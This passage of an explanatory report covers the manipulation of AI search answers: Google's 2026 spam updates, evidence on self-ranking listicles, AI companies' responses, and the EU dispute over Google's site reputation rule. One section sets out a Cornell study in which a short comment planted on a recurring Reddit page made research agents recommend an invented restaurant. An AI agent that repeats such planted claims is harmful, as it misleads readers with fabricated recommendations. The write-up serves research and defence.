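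Google occasionally releases spam updates, which improve SpamBrain without adding rules. It released four in 2026, in March (Google's status page), June (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out*, 2026), August (Google's status page) and September (Schwartz, *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, 2026).

| Started | Time to complete | Days since the previous update started |
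|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Under 20 hours | |
| 24 June | 2 days | 92 |
| 18 August | 3 days | 55 |
| 24 September | A couple of weeks (expected) | 37 |

Google's spam updates came closer together during the year, which should leave spammers less time to profit from a method before Google counters it. But the dates don't show how much spam each update removed. Google described the June update only as "a normal spam update", and Search Engine Roundtable reported that it didn't target link spam or site reputation abuse.

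The 37 candidate sites suggest that a new network can survive an update at least briefly. The operator set them up nine days before the September update began, and at least one was still on Google's first page in early October.

In October, Google also revised its advice to platforms on user-generated spam. Google's *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform* had already recommended a clear abuse policy and simple obstacles for spammers, such as an unusual challenge for users to complete. According to *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026), the revision extended the advice to tools that let people publish generated pages or web apps. Google now suggests that platforms keep pages out of search by default if users make them only to share by link. It also recommends alerts for sudden jumps in new public pages, or for a few users producing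 a large share of them.

These alerts could catch someone who publishes thousands of generated articles on a free platform. They would probably miss the 27 articles that Liu and colleagues spread over nine platforms, because three ordinary-looking posts on a large site wouldn't register as a jump.

### Did the crackdown change AI answers?

The best evidence concerns lists in which companies rank the best products in their field and put themselves first. Marketers have used these lists heavily to influence AI answers, because the lists match the wording of questions such as "what is the best survey software?" They resemble Germain's hot-dog ranking, except that they promote real products.

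The search consultant Lily Ray, in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, collected AI Overviews for 100 business software searches on three dates between April and June 2026, and 80 of the searches produced one. Ray counted 323 citations of lists in which a company had ranked itself first. In 224 of them (69%), the Overview didn't recommend that company. For "best survey software", for example, the Overview cited two lists by Pollfish but recommended several competitors from those lists, including SurveyMonkey and Google Forms.

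Ray concluded that Google had changed how it used these lists. Her data fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because she had no comparable figures from before April. An Overview that combined several sources would tend to favour well-known products anyway, since small companies usually praise the market leaders as well as themselves in their lists. Ray also pooled the results from her three dates, two of which fell on or before the day Google announced the May change, so the 69% doesn't measure that change's effect.

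A later measurement suggests that the lists became less effective. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports on an essay that Ray published in October. By then, citations of the lists had fallen by 38%, and 83% of the answers that cited a list did not recommend the company that published it. If these figures are comparable with the earlier ones, the lists would now win recommendations about a third as often. For every 100 lists that Google once cited, 31 won a recommendation, whereas Google would now cite 62, and about 11 would win one.

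Ray works with companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, as Rijo noted. Other evidence on these lists also comes from people who work in search marketing, and it is mixed:

- Ray found that more than 40 sites that used such lists heavily began losing search traffic around 20 January 2026. Most also had other problems, such as large amounts of AI-generated text.
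- Growth Memo, a newsletter about search, compared 24,000 results for 2,400 searches, starting in January. Companies' own lists had gained traffic since Google's January change, by a median of 38%, as PPC Land reported. This figure has no connection with Ray's 38%.
- Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covered 232,000 citations over 12 weeks. Self-ranking lists made up about 4% of ChatGPT's citations and 10% to 11% of those on the other services, with no lasting decline on any of them. The company published the analysis in March 2026, before Google changed its policy.
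- Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that ChatGPT's citations of lists of all kinds fell by 30% in a month, from about 160,000 to 111,000, while AI Overviews cited them as often as before or more often.

PPC Land suggested that both January results could be right if Google had penalised a small group of companies that used self-ranking lists heavily and left other companies' lists alone. That seems the most likely explanation. The evidence that AI Overviews later used these lists less comes mainly from Ray's work, and nobody has shown that the May policy caused the drop.

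Ray's searches were also all for business software, and many other pages discuss the same products. Google can discount a company's praise for itself by comparing it with what other pages recommend. But it may have no other sources on the Eastmere bridge or a council candidate.

### Why it is hard to stop manipulation at the source

Removing a spammer's website is much simpler than dealing with one harmful comment on a useful page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied the harder problem in AI research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They first gave three open agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved contained user-written material, on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube.

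Many of these pages appeared repeatedly. The researchers measured this as

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page / all questions on the topic

One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing products. An attacker can therefore search for a topic in advance, note which pages with public comments keep appearing, and add a comment to one of them. The attacker doesn't need to predict how a reader will word a question or what the agent will search for, and the page already has a reputation that a new website would lack.

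To test the attack without altering real pages, the researchers intercepted the agent's search results and added text to them. In one example, they added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant to the preview of a Reddit discussion about food in Austin, Texas. The agent then described the restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited Reddit.

When text was added to one page's search preview, the agent received the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the set-up. In those runs, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the invented product or place. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall rate of roughly 22% to 39%. When the agents read whole Reddit discussions, in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the words, 30% to 53% of the reports still mentioned the product or place.

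Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the full attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without putting false text on the live web. But they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research led to user-generated pages, so it has some exposure to the attack. Their topics were mainly products, health and money, and an agent might treat a comment about the news differently.

In the paper's tests of defences, leaving out all user-generated pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and simple checks for unusual text in the sources or the finished reports didn't reliably detect it. Google has a similar problem enforcing its own rules, because demoting a whole Reddit discussion over one planted comment would also hide everyone else's contributions. Its site reputation rule doesn't apply to forums and comment sections, and finding the planted comment falls largely to the platform's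 moderators.

Reddit moderators are usually volunteers and may not know what to look for, since a 12-word restaurant tip isn't obviously spam. One group that discusses medical supplements changed its moderation after an early version of the Cornell paper led it to recognise that marketers were targeting it. The researchers adapted 460 questions from such groups and found that altering one page could make an agent recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

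In *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Southern (2026) drew on the paper to argue that Google would struggle to apply its new policy, and noted that the company hadn't explained how it would do so. Southern also mentioned labels that give readers context for some Reddit material. Such a label can show that a claim came from a forum, but not that the poster owns the restaurant.

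### What the AI companies have done

Microsoft also runs a search engine, Bing, and its guidelines for site owners have gone further than Google's by naming prompt injection as a reason to demote or remove a site. Its researchers also exposed the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier. Microsoft has licensed NewsGuard's data for Copilot, but Copilot still cited partisan sites in just over half of its answers in NewsGuard's election audit.

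OpenAI has been more general, telling NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources and that the company acts on reported problems. Anthropic has published detailed tests of how well Claude resists planted instructions, but these don't measure which news sites Claude treats as reliable. Anthropic and Perplexity let developers who build on their search tools choose sites to allow or block, which helps people making news apps but does little for those who use the companies' own chatbots.

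Much of the companies' visible action has followed press reports. According to Gizmodo, Google withdrew some AI summaries after a *Guardian* investigation. Microsoft also withdrew AI summaries for the searches that Bing had failed in NPR's test, but ChatGPT kept citing the Kalamazoo Beacon after NPR asked OpenAI about it.

A quick fix, such as blocking one summary, helps the next person who asks the same question, but it can make a product look safer than it is. A reporter who repeats the search will find the problem gone, even if a slightly different question still produces it. Checking whether the company has fixed the underlying weakness would require testing the product with new false stories that no reporter has sent the company.

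None of the four companies seems to have published enough for outsiders to do this systematically. It is unclear how much weight their products give to a site's age or ownership, which news sites they exclude, how many they remove for manipulation, and how long a removal takes. Google doesn't publish its ranking formula either, and secrecy makes the system harder to game. But a company could report how many sites it removed and its average response time without telling spammers how it found them.

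Source ratings are one of the few protections that readers can see. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension has shown its ratings beside the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini answers. OpenAI and Google don't provide the ratings themselves, so only people who buy and install the extension see them, and these people are probably more careful about sources than most. The ratings appear after the chatbot has chosen its sources and written its answer, so they can warn readers about a poor source but not exclude it.

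### The publishers' complaint about Google's rules

News publishers have objected most strongly to the site reputation rule. Many earn money from pages they produce with commercial partners, such as collections of discount codes. Google can demote a section of such pages if it decides the section exists mainly to exploit the newspaper's ranking.

On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into the practice under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The act requires Google to give publishers' sites fair and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). The Commission said Google's rule appeared to hurt a common and legitimate source of income for publishers. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, wanted to ensure that publishers weren't losing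 important revenue "at a difficult time for the industry".

Google called the investigation misguided. Its post *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* gives the example of a payday lender that pays a respected site to carry its page, so that both readers and ranking software treat the lender's claims as the site's own. Google added that a German court had dismissed a similar complaint and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

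Google normally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site, so a paid page on a newspaper's site is valuable to a spammer. If the ferry company paid the Courier to carry its bridge article, the article could benefit from the paper's years of honest reporting. But a discount section may be useful to readers and help pay for that reporting. Google tests whether the publisher has real control over the content. Its reviewers judge this from design, quality, named authors, copies on other sites and similar signs, which leave plenty of room for disagreement.

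Google offered changes in the spring of 2026 but didn't publish them in full, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News* (2026). In July the Commission fined the company a total of €890 million under the same law, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The two fines were for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers on Google Play, not for the spam rule.

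The new arrangement began on 30 August. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under this rule no longer affect results for people in the European Economic Area (EEA; the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the disputed section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The manual actions still apply elsewhere. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider, and some can then take the dispute to mediation.

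A paid page could therefore benefit from a newspaper's reputation for longer in Paris than in New York, because the separation isn't automatic and doesn't end that benefit immediately. The difference presumably extends to AI Overviews, since Google's spam policy now covers them. Nobody seems to have measured whether European readers have received more spam as a result.

The American think tank ITIF criticised the change as a cost of the European law in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026). The Commission welcomed the change, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called it a "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers", although Google has kept the rule and changed only its effect in Europe. Regnier said the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new version, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. By early December 2026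 the Commission did not appear to have formally closed the investigation.
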